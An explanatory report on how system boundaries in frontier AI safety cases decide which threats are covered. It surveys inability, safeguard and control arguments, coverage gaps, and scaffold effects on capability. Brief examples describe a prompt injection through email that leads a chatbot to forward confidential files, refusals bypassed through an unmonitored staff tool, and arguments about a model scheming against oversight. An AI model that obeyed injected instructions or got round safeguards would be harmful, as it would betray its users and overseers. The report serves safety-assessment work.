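# System boundaries in frontier AI safety cases and the threats they leave out

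## What a safety case is and what it means to draw a system boundary

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Industries including aviation, car manufacturing and healthcare now use safety cases. Since about 2024, governments, researchers and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. A safety case covers only the system, use and setting its authors choose, never everything that could go wrong with a technology. The system boundary is the line they draw around the system, together with the limits they put on its users, uses and time in service.

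### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four parts of a safety case: an objective, which defines "safe enough"; arguments that the system meets the objective; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, the conditions under which the case holds. In their sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. They expect early real cases to be vaguer, or to use stand-ins for risk, such as a list of abilities the model must not have.

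The developer has the burden of proof. A reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, so a list of good practices the developer followed is not enough. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. A safety case covers one system, whereas the safety frameworks that AI companies also publish are company-wide policies for handling risk.

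Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not push companies to think through their own risks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the method, though most practitioners believe in it. Some critics think it produces false confidence.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, is a pattern for arguing that a model is too weak to do serious damage through hacking. Its top-level claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would give attackers no real help with conventional cyberattacks, even with no safeguards in place, and the second is that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. To support the first, the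 developer describes ways an attacker might use the model, turns them into test exercises and runs the model on them. The scores are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the scores to the claim, which is that a model that cannot complete an exercise could not carry out the real attack either.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the case. For example, if the testers gave the model only a chat window, but a real attacker would connect it to hacking tools, the scores could be accurate and still be weak evidence about the attack. Feakins and colleagues raise a doubt about the template itself, which places evidence directly beneath the claim about new kinds of attack without an argument for why that evidence should be enough.

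In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment's claim, a reader needs to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. This assumes that the components are independent, and a case with several separate lines of argument for the same claim might not need such high confidence in each component. But a full safety case has many more than seven components.

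### Models and the systems around them

Much of the difficulty in drawing boundaries in AI comes from the difference between a model and a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components so that people can use them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

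A model's weights are numbers learned in training. They set how strongly its internal nodes connect and largely determine what it produces from a given input. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by training it further on additional data, which changes the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, fine-tune it at home.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or the ability to work through many steps. It can turn a model that answers questions into an agent that opens files and runs programs. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep the system from causing harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and others are separate software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

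The same model weights can run in a chatbot with filters, in a coding tool without them, and on a stranger's computer. A safety case for GPT-5, the model, would therefore differ from one for ChatGPT, the product.

### Inability arguments, safeguard arguments and the rest

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer might make into categories that much later work has adopted. The simplest is the inability argument, which claims that the system lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. They require this claim to hold in any realistic setting, including unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and the model must fail the test exercises even after testers have fine-tuned it to pass them. The testers must also be about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues concede that this last condition could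 be hard to justify, because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task.

Once a model can perform a dangerous task, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer can instead make a safeguard argument, which is that protective measures around the model prevent the harm even though the model is capable of it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

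*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. Its top-level claim begins with the words "Given safeguards". The safeguards are training to refuse, identity checks on new accounts, filters on requests and answers, account bans, cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks (tricks that get past the safeguards), and updates every 24 hours to fix the weaknesses found. Hired attackers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests through, and a quantitative model converts those times into an estimate of risk. One sub-claim is that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working throughout the deployment. Another restricts the attackers considered to novices, on the grounds that the assistant adds risk only by helping them along one named pathway. The paper defines a novice as someone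 with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

A successful inability argument holds wherever the model's weights are, but a safeguard argument holds only where the safeguards are in place, so its author has to state exactly which safeguards are running and who runs them.

The 2024 scheme has three other categories. A control argument is that measures such as monitoring would stop the AI from causing harm even if it tried to. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe. The labels are not yet standard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, uses "control safety case" for a safeguard argument against human misuse.

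### Drawing the line

The most usable recipe for a boundary comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, who tried out their method on a fictional robotics company. They ask the author of a safety case to sort the world into three parts:

- The assured system is everything whose safe behaviour the safety case itself undertakes to show.
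- The environment is what surrounds the assured system. The case relies on it, or makes assumptions about it, without showing it to be safe.
- Out of scope is whatever the author openly declines to consider.

If an assumption about the environment is false, the argument may fail, so someone should check that assumption. The argument does not depend on out-of-scope items, but it gives the reader no assurance about them either.

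A system boundary can include people as well as software. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues count the contractors who review suspicious outputs as part of what they call the AI macrosystem, and place users, online services and physical infrastructure outside it, in the "deployment setting".

A vague boundary invites a particular kind of cheating, often without anyone intending it. *A formal theory on problem space as a semantic world model* (2026), a systems engineering paper, describes how a part counts as in scope while someone is claiming credit for it and as out of scope once it fails. An AI company would be doing this if it listed its monitoring team among the safeguards and then, when a reviewer asked how many alerts the team misses, replied that staffing was outside the case. The paper's remedy is to assign every entity to exactly one class and leave it there. (Its own classes are the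 system, external systems and the operational environment, so it has no separate place for things that an author declines to consider.)

Besides identifying the system's components, a safety case author has to state who may use the system, for what, and until when. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls statements with such limits "constrained claims" and gives the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. Buhl and colleagues propose that the scope list the uses it excludes, such as medical diagnosis; the changes the developer may make without updating the case; and an expiry date, perhaps two years away. They add in a footnote that the developer may need to explain how it will keep people from the excluded uses. This point deserves more prominence, because declaring a use out of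 scope does not prevent it.

Researchers also disagree about when a safety case should begin. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for a "deployment window", the period in which the system operates, with a new assessment before any extension. Feakins and colleagues object that this is too late. They argue that safety cases in established industries are developed alongside the system from first design to retirement, so an AI safety case should also cover decisions about training.

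The position of the system boundary determines which threats a safety case addresses, and nothing in the technology fixes that position. A narrow boundary makes the argument easier, but a developer selling a general-purpose product has commercial reasons to want a wide one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws the boundary around the entire company that develops the AI, on the grounds that the danger is greatest when AI systems can alter the company's own code and infrastructure.

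### One coding assistant, divided up

Take a software company that rents access to a model from an AI developer and gives its programmers an assistant built on it. The assistant reads the company's code, runs tests and proposes changes. One reasonable division would be this:

| Part of the boundary | What falls in it |
|---|---|
| Assured system | The model as the company has configured it, with its scaffold and list of permissions; the isolated machine on which it runs code; the software that scans its proposed changes; the programmers who approve them |
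| Environment | The model as the supplier delivers it; the supplier's servers and security; the internet and public code libraries; the company's login system and its other departments |
| Out of scope | Use by anyone outside the programming team; code for medical or industrial equipment; versions that somebody has fine-tuned; theft of the weights from the supplier |
| Users, uses and time | Authorised programmers; proposed changes to two internal codebases; three months |

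The model is the odd entry because it appears twice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make the same split in their example, where the customer vouches for the configured assistant and relies on the underlying model as supplied. That seems right for a customer, who can test how the assistant behaves in its own setup but cannot see how the supplier trained the model. A supplier writing its own safety case would probably put the model inside the boundary and treat the customer's scaffold and permissions as part of the environment.

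The programmers who approve changes could also fall on either side of the system boundary. If the company simply assumes that they read carefully, they belong in the environment. If it includes them in the assured system, it has to show that they read carefully, for example by planting faulty changes and counting how many they approve.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues limits that customers can already set on real coding tools. The coding agent Devin works in a closed-off environment with access to chosen code repositories, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot has options that allow or deny individual tools. These limits determine what an assistant can access, which is different from the boundary of the assured system. For example, the assistant in the table can read public code libraries, which nobody at the company has shown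 to be safe.

### Missing guidance for systems in many parts

A company that had to fill in such a table would find little outside help. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (April 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and found limited guidance on how to draw boundaries for systems that are composite, highly modular or assembled from vendors' parts. They regard frontier AI as such a system.

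Existing standards start from an organisation's role. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suggests that an organisation work out whether it is a producer, provider or customer of AI. These roles can overlap in frontier AI. Google and Microsoft are both producers and providers, and a customer who fine-tunes a model begins to resemble a producer. There is also no standard way to list what a system depends on or who is responsible at each interface, although some government agencies have proposed "AI bills of materials", roughly ingredient lists for AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues expect blind spots where the parts of a system join, and weaker accountability further down the supply chain.

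They class this as a problem in which frontier AI strains established risk management, rather than one in which companies fail to apply agreed methods. They name regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies as the people to solve it. Their review covers risk management in general, of which safety cases are one tool, so it is indirect evidence about system boundaries in safety cases. But a published safety case has the same gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no description of whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or also included its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

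## How the boundary decides which threats are covered

If a safety case doesn't make clear whether "the AI model" includes its tools and guardrails, readers can't tell which threats it covers. It helps to think in terms of configurations, each a specific combination of model version, connected software, safeguards, access route and date. For example, Gemini 2.5 with a tool for running code and the public filters, used through a paid account in March, is one configuration. Removing the filters or using the same setup in June would make it a different configuration.

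### The rule

A successful safety case shows that the risk is acceptable for some set of configurations, S. A threat here means one route to harm, and every route needs certain configurations to work. For example, a thief who wants to run the model without filters needs a copy of the weights on a machine that has none. If R is the set of configurations a route needs, the case covers the threat only when S contains all of R (R ⊆ S).

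If even one of those configurations lies outside S, the safety case does not cover the threat. The route may still be safe, but the case gives the reader no additional reason to think so.

It is a mistake to describe a safety case only by the harm it covers, such as "biological weapons", because the same harm can come about through several routes. A case might rule out serious help with biological weapons through the public chatbot but not through stolen weights.

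Two safety cases can both be correct and still leave a coverage gap, which is a credible route to harm that no safety case in force addresses. Suppose a company has a sound case for its public product and another for the tools its staff use. An employee experiments with the staff tool, which has no account bans, until he finds wording that gets past the model's refusals, and then uses that wording on the public product. Neither case covers this route, because it depends on both systems and each case covers only one.

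*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes a similar point about safeguards. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a safety engineering method that looks for hazards in how parts of a system control one another. An AI product may have input filters, output monitors, identity checks and an incident response team, and the paper warns that interactions between them could produce behaviour that nobody would see by analysing each one alone. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not demonstrate it, but the employee's route shows how easily it could happen.

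### How threats drop out

The simplest way to leave out a threat is to exclude a component it depends on. For example, a developer might test a chatbot on its own and write a safety case that excludes the optional connection to users' email. A stranger then sends a user an email with hidden instructions. The chatbot reads the inbox, follows the instructions and forwards confidential files. Every test result in the case could still be accurate, because the attack needs the email connection and the case covers no configuration that includes it.

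A safety case can also leave out a threat because it assumes conditions that hold in one setting but not another. Barrett and colleagues met this problem when they tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument was about use inside Google, where staff oversee the model. Customers who buy access to the model do not get that oversight, so any route to harm that it would have blocked is open again.

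Access routes are easy to leave out of the description of a system. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the hypothetical model, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and reports suspicious users to a member of staff. Suppose the developer also hires contractors to grade the model's answers through a testing page that the assistant does not monitor. A contractor who sells his login creates a route that is missing from that description, even though the weights and the company are the same.

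A safety case can stop covering a threat even when the system hasn't changed, because a date is part of the configuration. The case for the fictional robotics company in Barrett and colleagues' trial lasts three months. A move from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6 would end its coverage sooner, and the updated agent could not merge code again until someone had revalidated it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for one year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompting, so it doesn't cover an attacker who downloads a much better scaffold in month 14, even if the model and its filters are the same.

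The last way to leave out a threat is to hand it to somebody else, which is the hardest to spot from a single document. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats safeguards against misuse separately from protection of the weights, since many of the safeguards could fail against someone who has the weights. This division is sensible, but it works only if someone also argues that the weights are adequately protected. If the misuse team writes "for theft, see the security case" and the security team lists its controls without arguing that they are enough, neither team has covered theft.

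Sorting risks into categories can also leave threats out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind's safety framework divides risks into misuse, machine learning research and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing the wrong aims). A criminal exploiting a misaligned model falls partly under misuse and partly under misalignment, and the framework does not cover the combination.

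A safety case can also leave out harms below a certain size, although strictly this limits the claim rather than the configurations. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazard only once it threatens billions of dollars of damage, and who decides that. They mention models that flatter their users, which could cause psychological harm well short of a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues faced the same problem because they took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, and many customers would find much smaller losses unacceptable.

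### A worked example with invented figures

A narrow boundary matters more when more of the risk lies outside it. The figures below are invented. They give the chance that each of three access routes to an imaginary model leads to severe harm within a year.

| Access route | Yearly chance of severe harm (invented) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | 1 in 10,000 | about 7% |
| Use by the developer's staff | 4 in 10,000 | about 27% |
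| Access by contractors | 10 in 10,000 | about 67% |
| All three | about 15 in 10,000 | 100% |

For the chance that at least one of two things happens, Clymer and colleagues give the rule P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]. If the three routes are independent of one another, the rule extends to:

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0015

Because the chances are so small, the combined chance is almost equal to their sum. A true safety case for the public product alone therefore covers 1/15 of the total, or about 7%. It shows that this 1 in 10,000 chance is acceptable but does not remove it, and it gives no information about the remaining 14 in 10,000.

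The result does not depend much on whether the routes fail independently. If they tended to fail in the same years, the total would be lower than 15 in 10,000, but it could not fall below the contractors' 10, so the product's share could not rise above 10%. Routes that combine two kinds of access would lower the share, to 5% if they added another 5 in 10,000.

Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the time a system operates. Suppose the developer adopts that limit for one year. The public product's risk of 0.01% is within the limit, but the risk from the company as a whole, 0.15%, exceeds it.

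Writing a separate case for each route and holding each to 0.1% (10 in 10,000) wouldn't be enough either. If the developer tightened contractor access until the chance through that route fell to 9 in 10,000, all three cases would pass, but the total would be 14 in 10,000, still over the limit. The limit has to apply to the combined total, because otherwise a developer could meet any limit by dividing the system into enough pieces.

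In this example, a product's share of use can also differ from its share of risk. The public product might account for 99% of all conversations with the model. A safety case for it would then seem broad when judged by use, but it would cover only a fifteenth of the risk.

Nobody can draw up such a table for a real model with much confidence. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI developers mostly define their limits by capability level rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer today could therefore usually list the routes that its safety case leaves out but could not put a credible percentage on each, and that uncertainty is a reason to list them all.

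### When a case combines several arguments

Most serious safety cases will need more than one type of argument, and each type may hold for a different set of configurations. If the top-level claim needs all of the arguments, the combined case covers only the configurations where they all hold.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not lead to severe harm through either hacking or biological weapons. For hacking it has an inability argument. Testers found that the model could not carry out a serious attack, but they tested only the original weights, and the argument excludes fine-tuned versions. For biological weapons the model is capable enough to be dangerous, so the developer relies on a safeguard argument about the filters on the public interface. There are four combinations to check:

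| | Public interface, with filters | Any other access, without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Both arguments hold | Only the hacking argument holds |
| Fine-tuned model | Only the biological argument holds | Neither holds |

The combined claim covers only one of the four boxes, the unmodified model on the public interface. A summary such as "the model cannot hack, and safeguards prevent biological misuse" would suggest much broader coverage. Even the entry in the lower left box holds only if the safeguard argument relies entirely on filters. If the argument also relies on the model's training to refuse, fine-tuning could undo that training, and the box would be empty.

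Time limits shrink the overlap in the same way. If the inability argument holds for a year but the developer has to retest the filters every three months, the combined claim holds for three months.

The claim covers more boxes if the arguments are alternatives. If both were about hacking, and either one were enough to rule it out, the claim would hold in every box where at least one argument holds, which is three of the four. Engineers have good reason to like this redundancy, but an author has to make clear whether the arguments are joined by "and" or by "or", because the claim holds in three boxes with "or" and only one with "and".

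An argument may also cover less than its label suggests. The hacking argument above, for example, is not a full inability argument under Clymer and colleagues' 2024 scheme, because it depends on keeping people from fine-tuning the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* similarly counts a refusal that the model learned in training as an intrinsic limit, and a refusal by a filter around the model as a control.

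### Boundary gaps, missed threats and false assumptions

Not every threat that gets past a safety case does so because of the boundary, and the remedies differ.

A boundary gap occurs when a threat's route to harm needs a configuration outside the system boundary, S. The safety case can be entirely correct and still not cover the threat. More testing inside the boundary won't help, so someone has to widen the boundary, write another case, or prevent the configuration from being used.

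A missed threat is one whose whole route lies inside the boundary but which the author did not think of. Barrett and colleagues found some in their own work when, after drafting the case for the robotics company, they compared it with what is known about employees who turn against their employers. They had not considered whether the coding agent might influence the staff around it, teach a malicious employee new skills, or help an outsider get at the company's systems and data. All of these could happen with the agent exactly as the company had set it up, so a wider boundary would not have helped. The team found them through a better search for hazards.

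A false assumption is a mistake about a configuration that the case does claim to cover. One premise in DeepMind's case was that humans under the company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, which would mean that a model needs to be very stealthy to cause any. *Lessons from External Review* disputes this premise with two accidents at other companies. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Each accident happened because one bad change got through ordinary checks, without anyone trying to hide it.

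CrowdStrike is the better example because the losses from that accident meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or more than about 100 deaths. The reviewers put the CrowdStrike losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, while Knight Capital's loss was below the threshold. Neither accident happened at Google, whose oversight may be stricter, so the examples weaken the premise but don't refute it for Google.

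The same fact, such as weak oversight, can be a boundary gap for one reader and a false assumption for another. DeepMind's argument assumes a certain level of oversight at Google. If the actual oversight is weaker, the argument fails in the setting it was written for, though DeepMind can fix this by strengthening the oversight. A customer who lacks that oversight is outside the boundary, even if Google's own oversight is excellent. The argument may still be good where it applies, but the customer needs a new one about their own controls.

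### Disclosed and hidden exclusions

An exclusion is disclosed when the document states what it leaves out. The 2025 safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues explicitly excludes another way of ruling out misuse, the argument that openly released models offset their dangers by strengthening society's defences. A reader who wants to know whether releasing the weights would be safe can therefore see that this case will not help. One reason Buhl and colleagues give for writing down the scope is that governments and companies that build on a model could use it to avoid unsafe uses or address risks the case does not cover.

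Hidden exclusions probably arise more often from loose wording than from concealment. The top-level claim in the diagram of DeepMind's case is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the surrounding text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, which is narrower. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to stop severe harm whatever the model's motives. But they could not tell whether the claim covered honest mistakes or human misuse of a scheming model. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Careless reading does not explain these ambiguities, since six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months.

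One way to test a safety case for hidden exclusions is to describe a specific route to harm to two readers who have only the document, and ask each whether the case covers it. If they disagree, or neither can tell, the boundary is too vague about that route.

Developers can disclose only the exclusions they know about. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. For example, a company that has never considered that contractors might sell their logins will not disclose that it has excluded that threat.

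Disclosing a limit does not enforce it, and *A Structured Approach* asks for evidence that something does. It also describes a stronger kind of claim, that the system is safe within tested limits, detects when it has left them, and then stops, does less or hands over to a human. A coding assistant, for example, might refuse to start if it finds an unapproved tool or an unassessed model version. A developer who can show that such a mechanism works has shown that the excluded configuration is hard to reach. But the mechanism then belongs inside the boundary, and the case has to show that people cannot easily bypass it.

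### Does narrow scoping mislead?

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. The total risk from a model comes from all the configurations in which people run it or credibly could.
2. A narrow safety case shows that the risk is acceptable for only some of those configurations.
3. The configurations left out carry a substantial part of the risk.
4. People who read the case, or hear about it, take it as an assurance about the model as a whole.
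5. So a narrow safety case can be true and still leave people believing that the total risk is lower than it is.

The premises about total risk and partial cover are almost true by definition, so they are hard to reject. The other two premises are factual claims.

Nobody has directly measured how much risk lies in the configurations that developers leave out, but there is some reason to expect a lot. Buhl and colleagues think that developers may have to narrow the scope of their safety cases to make them at all. If so, developers will tend to leave out the configurations they found hardest to argue for, and one common reason why safety is hard to argue for is that the system is not very safe. This inference is uncertain, since some configurations are hard to assess only because nobody has built the tests. Developers also have commercial reasons to want a wide boundary, but these give them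 little incentive to include staff and contractor access, where there is no customer to reassure.

There is less evidence that readers infer too much from a narrow safety case. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case were unsure of its scope, but they recognised this, so they were not misled. A better example comes from Feakins and colleagues, who criticise a paper by Bowen and colleagues for treating a safety case as a single document that, once compelling, means "testing can stop". Under the British military practice that Bowen and colleagues were describing, assessment in fact continues until equipment goes out of service. If researchers who write about AI safety can read that much into a safety case, ministers and journalists can too. This is only one example, though, and it concerns when testing ends, not which access routes a case covers.

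Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, that dividing the assessment into pieces weakens it even if readers make no mistakes. They criticize a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest stage of training. They argue that the stages affect one another, and that the great strength of a safety case is that it makes people look at the whole. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their design, with tests such as the one for bird strikes forming only one step in the argument. For the same reason, they want an AI safety case to cover decisions about training.

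Feakins and colleagues are right that the stages interact, but that doesn't rule out dividing the work. Under Clymer and colleagues' 2024 scheme, assessors divide a large deployment into small subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors it, and assess each alone. In a separate step, they consider what the subsystems might do together, to catch threats they would miss by assessing agents one at a time. For example, many agents could misbehave at once and overwhelm the people meant to respond, a jailbreak could spread from one agent to the next, or a large group could complete weapons research that no single agent could. The objection that stages interact is therefore decisive against a set of separate cases without such a step, but much weaker if the step is included. Other industries handle part of the problem with contracts between separately assessed parts.

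The main reply to the charge of misleading people is that every safety case has limits. In the 112 studies behind *A Structured Approach*, the most common kind of AI safety case makes a conditional claim. (The collection includes some older work on safety arguments in general, and it reflects researchers' habits more than companies'.) Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose system one by one. A case that claimed to cover everything would be either false or too vague to check. On this view, if someone concludes from a case for the public product that the whole company is safe, the fault is theirs and not the case's.

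Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the argument and denies only that the case's author is to blame for readers' wrong conclusions. To judge that, one has to look at the decision the case is meant to inform.

Suppose, using the same invented figures, that the developer has already trained the model and that staff and contractors will keep using it whether or not the public product is released. Releasing the product would then raise the risk from 14 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. A narrow safety case that covers only the product is the right basis for the board's decision about release, and it doesn't need to cover staff use. But if the board is deciding whether to train the model or keep running it, it needs the total risk of 15 in 10,000. If it relied on the narrow case for that decision, it would badly underestimate the risk.

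The two decisions are sometimes hard to separate. If releasing the product means hiring contractors to review the conversations that the filters flag, then the contractors' access results from the release, and the release adds 11 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The boundary has to include everything the decision causes, even things outside the product.

So the reply works when the safety case states its exclusions clearly and the decision is no broader than the case. If the exclusions are hidden, a board cannot match its decision to the case's boundary. The reply is also incomplete when the narrow case is the only safety case, which may be the usual situation at present. Someone will then make the broad decision anyway, using the document that exists. Telling that person not to rely on it is correct but doesn't help much unless someone at the company is also responsible for assessing the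 configurations that the case leaves out.

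## Software, tools and other AI systems connected to the model

The connected software is the part of a configuration that an outsider can change most easily. Someone who rents access to a model can write their own scaffold without touching the weights or telling the developer. The scaffold can be short. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, describes one respected coding scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, as roughly 100 lines of Python. A safety case that leaves the scaffold undefined, as Google DeepMind's did, is therefore vague about the part of the configuration most likely to vary.

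### Why one test sets no upper limit

Suppose a developer tests a model with scaffold A on a set of hacking exercises and records a score, C(A). An inability argument needs more than that. It needs the best score anyone could get, using any scaffold *s* within an attacker's reach, to stay below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. All the test establishes is that

C(A) ≤ max C(*s*)

The score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model succeeds with scaffold A, it can do the exercise. If it fails, the developer has learned only that the model cannot do the exercise with that scaffold, and it might still succeed with a better one. This is why Clymer and colleagues set a condition on the testers' skill.

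In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five ways to improve a finished model: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and the figures describe the models of that time. They also pointed out that a wide range of people could build such enhancements. This is still a problem for safety cases, because the developer doesn't control how good other people's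 scaffolds become.

### What tools, memory, search, time and extra agents add

Tools give a model information and abilities that its weights lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to figures that R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). An exam understates what tools can do, since a model can answer many of the questions unaided, whereas it can't break into other computers over a network without a network connection.

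Memory matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) got round this limit with a scaffold that replaced the earlier part of the running text with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model wrote the summary and continued from there. They always combined this form of memory with larger budgets and repeated attempts, so their results don't show how much the memory alone contributed.

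Search, meaning trying many answers, helped on all five benchmarks where it was measured. Models could submit up to 999 answers to a question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The second figure counts a question as correct if any of the model's answers was right, even one it later abandoned. The effect of feedback is relevant to hacking because an attacker often finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked.

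Longer running time has produced some of the largest measured effects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' "time horizon" on hacking exercises, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the exercises only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may understate capability more with each release. The effect varies by subject, though. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget raised scores by only 0.3 points on a set of hard coding tasks, and by about as little on a medical benchmark.

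Running several agents in parallel can improve or worsen performance. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total compute. Relative to a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on a financial task that divides neatly into parts to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. An attacker can choose to use teams only for tasks where they help, and has no reason to hold the compute constant.

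### The same model in different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from three companies on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds and had three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third made the model write a full plan before starting.

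On the harder questions, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 percentage points. This figure excludes runs spoiled by a software bug; counting those as failures halves the gap to 14. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results showed the opposite. The ReAct scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, so the tools may explain some of the gap. This makes the study weaker evidence about scaffolds alone, but an attacker can change both the scaffold and the tools.

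Studies can disagree about how much the scaffold matters, even for the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of coding tasks with mini-SWE-agent (76.8%) as with a far more elaborate scaffold (77.6%). But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists the same model at 45.9% on a harder coding benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. *AgencyBench* (2026) found a 20.5% improvement from Anthropic's software over a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios.

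The best evidence against a large effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, again using Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, with METR's general scaffold, using GPT-5. When METR resampled its data to test the comparisons, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, about what chance would give, and Codex beat METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed the result. METR cautions that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, while its tests run unattended.

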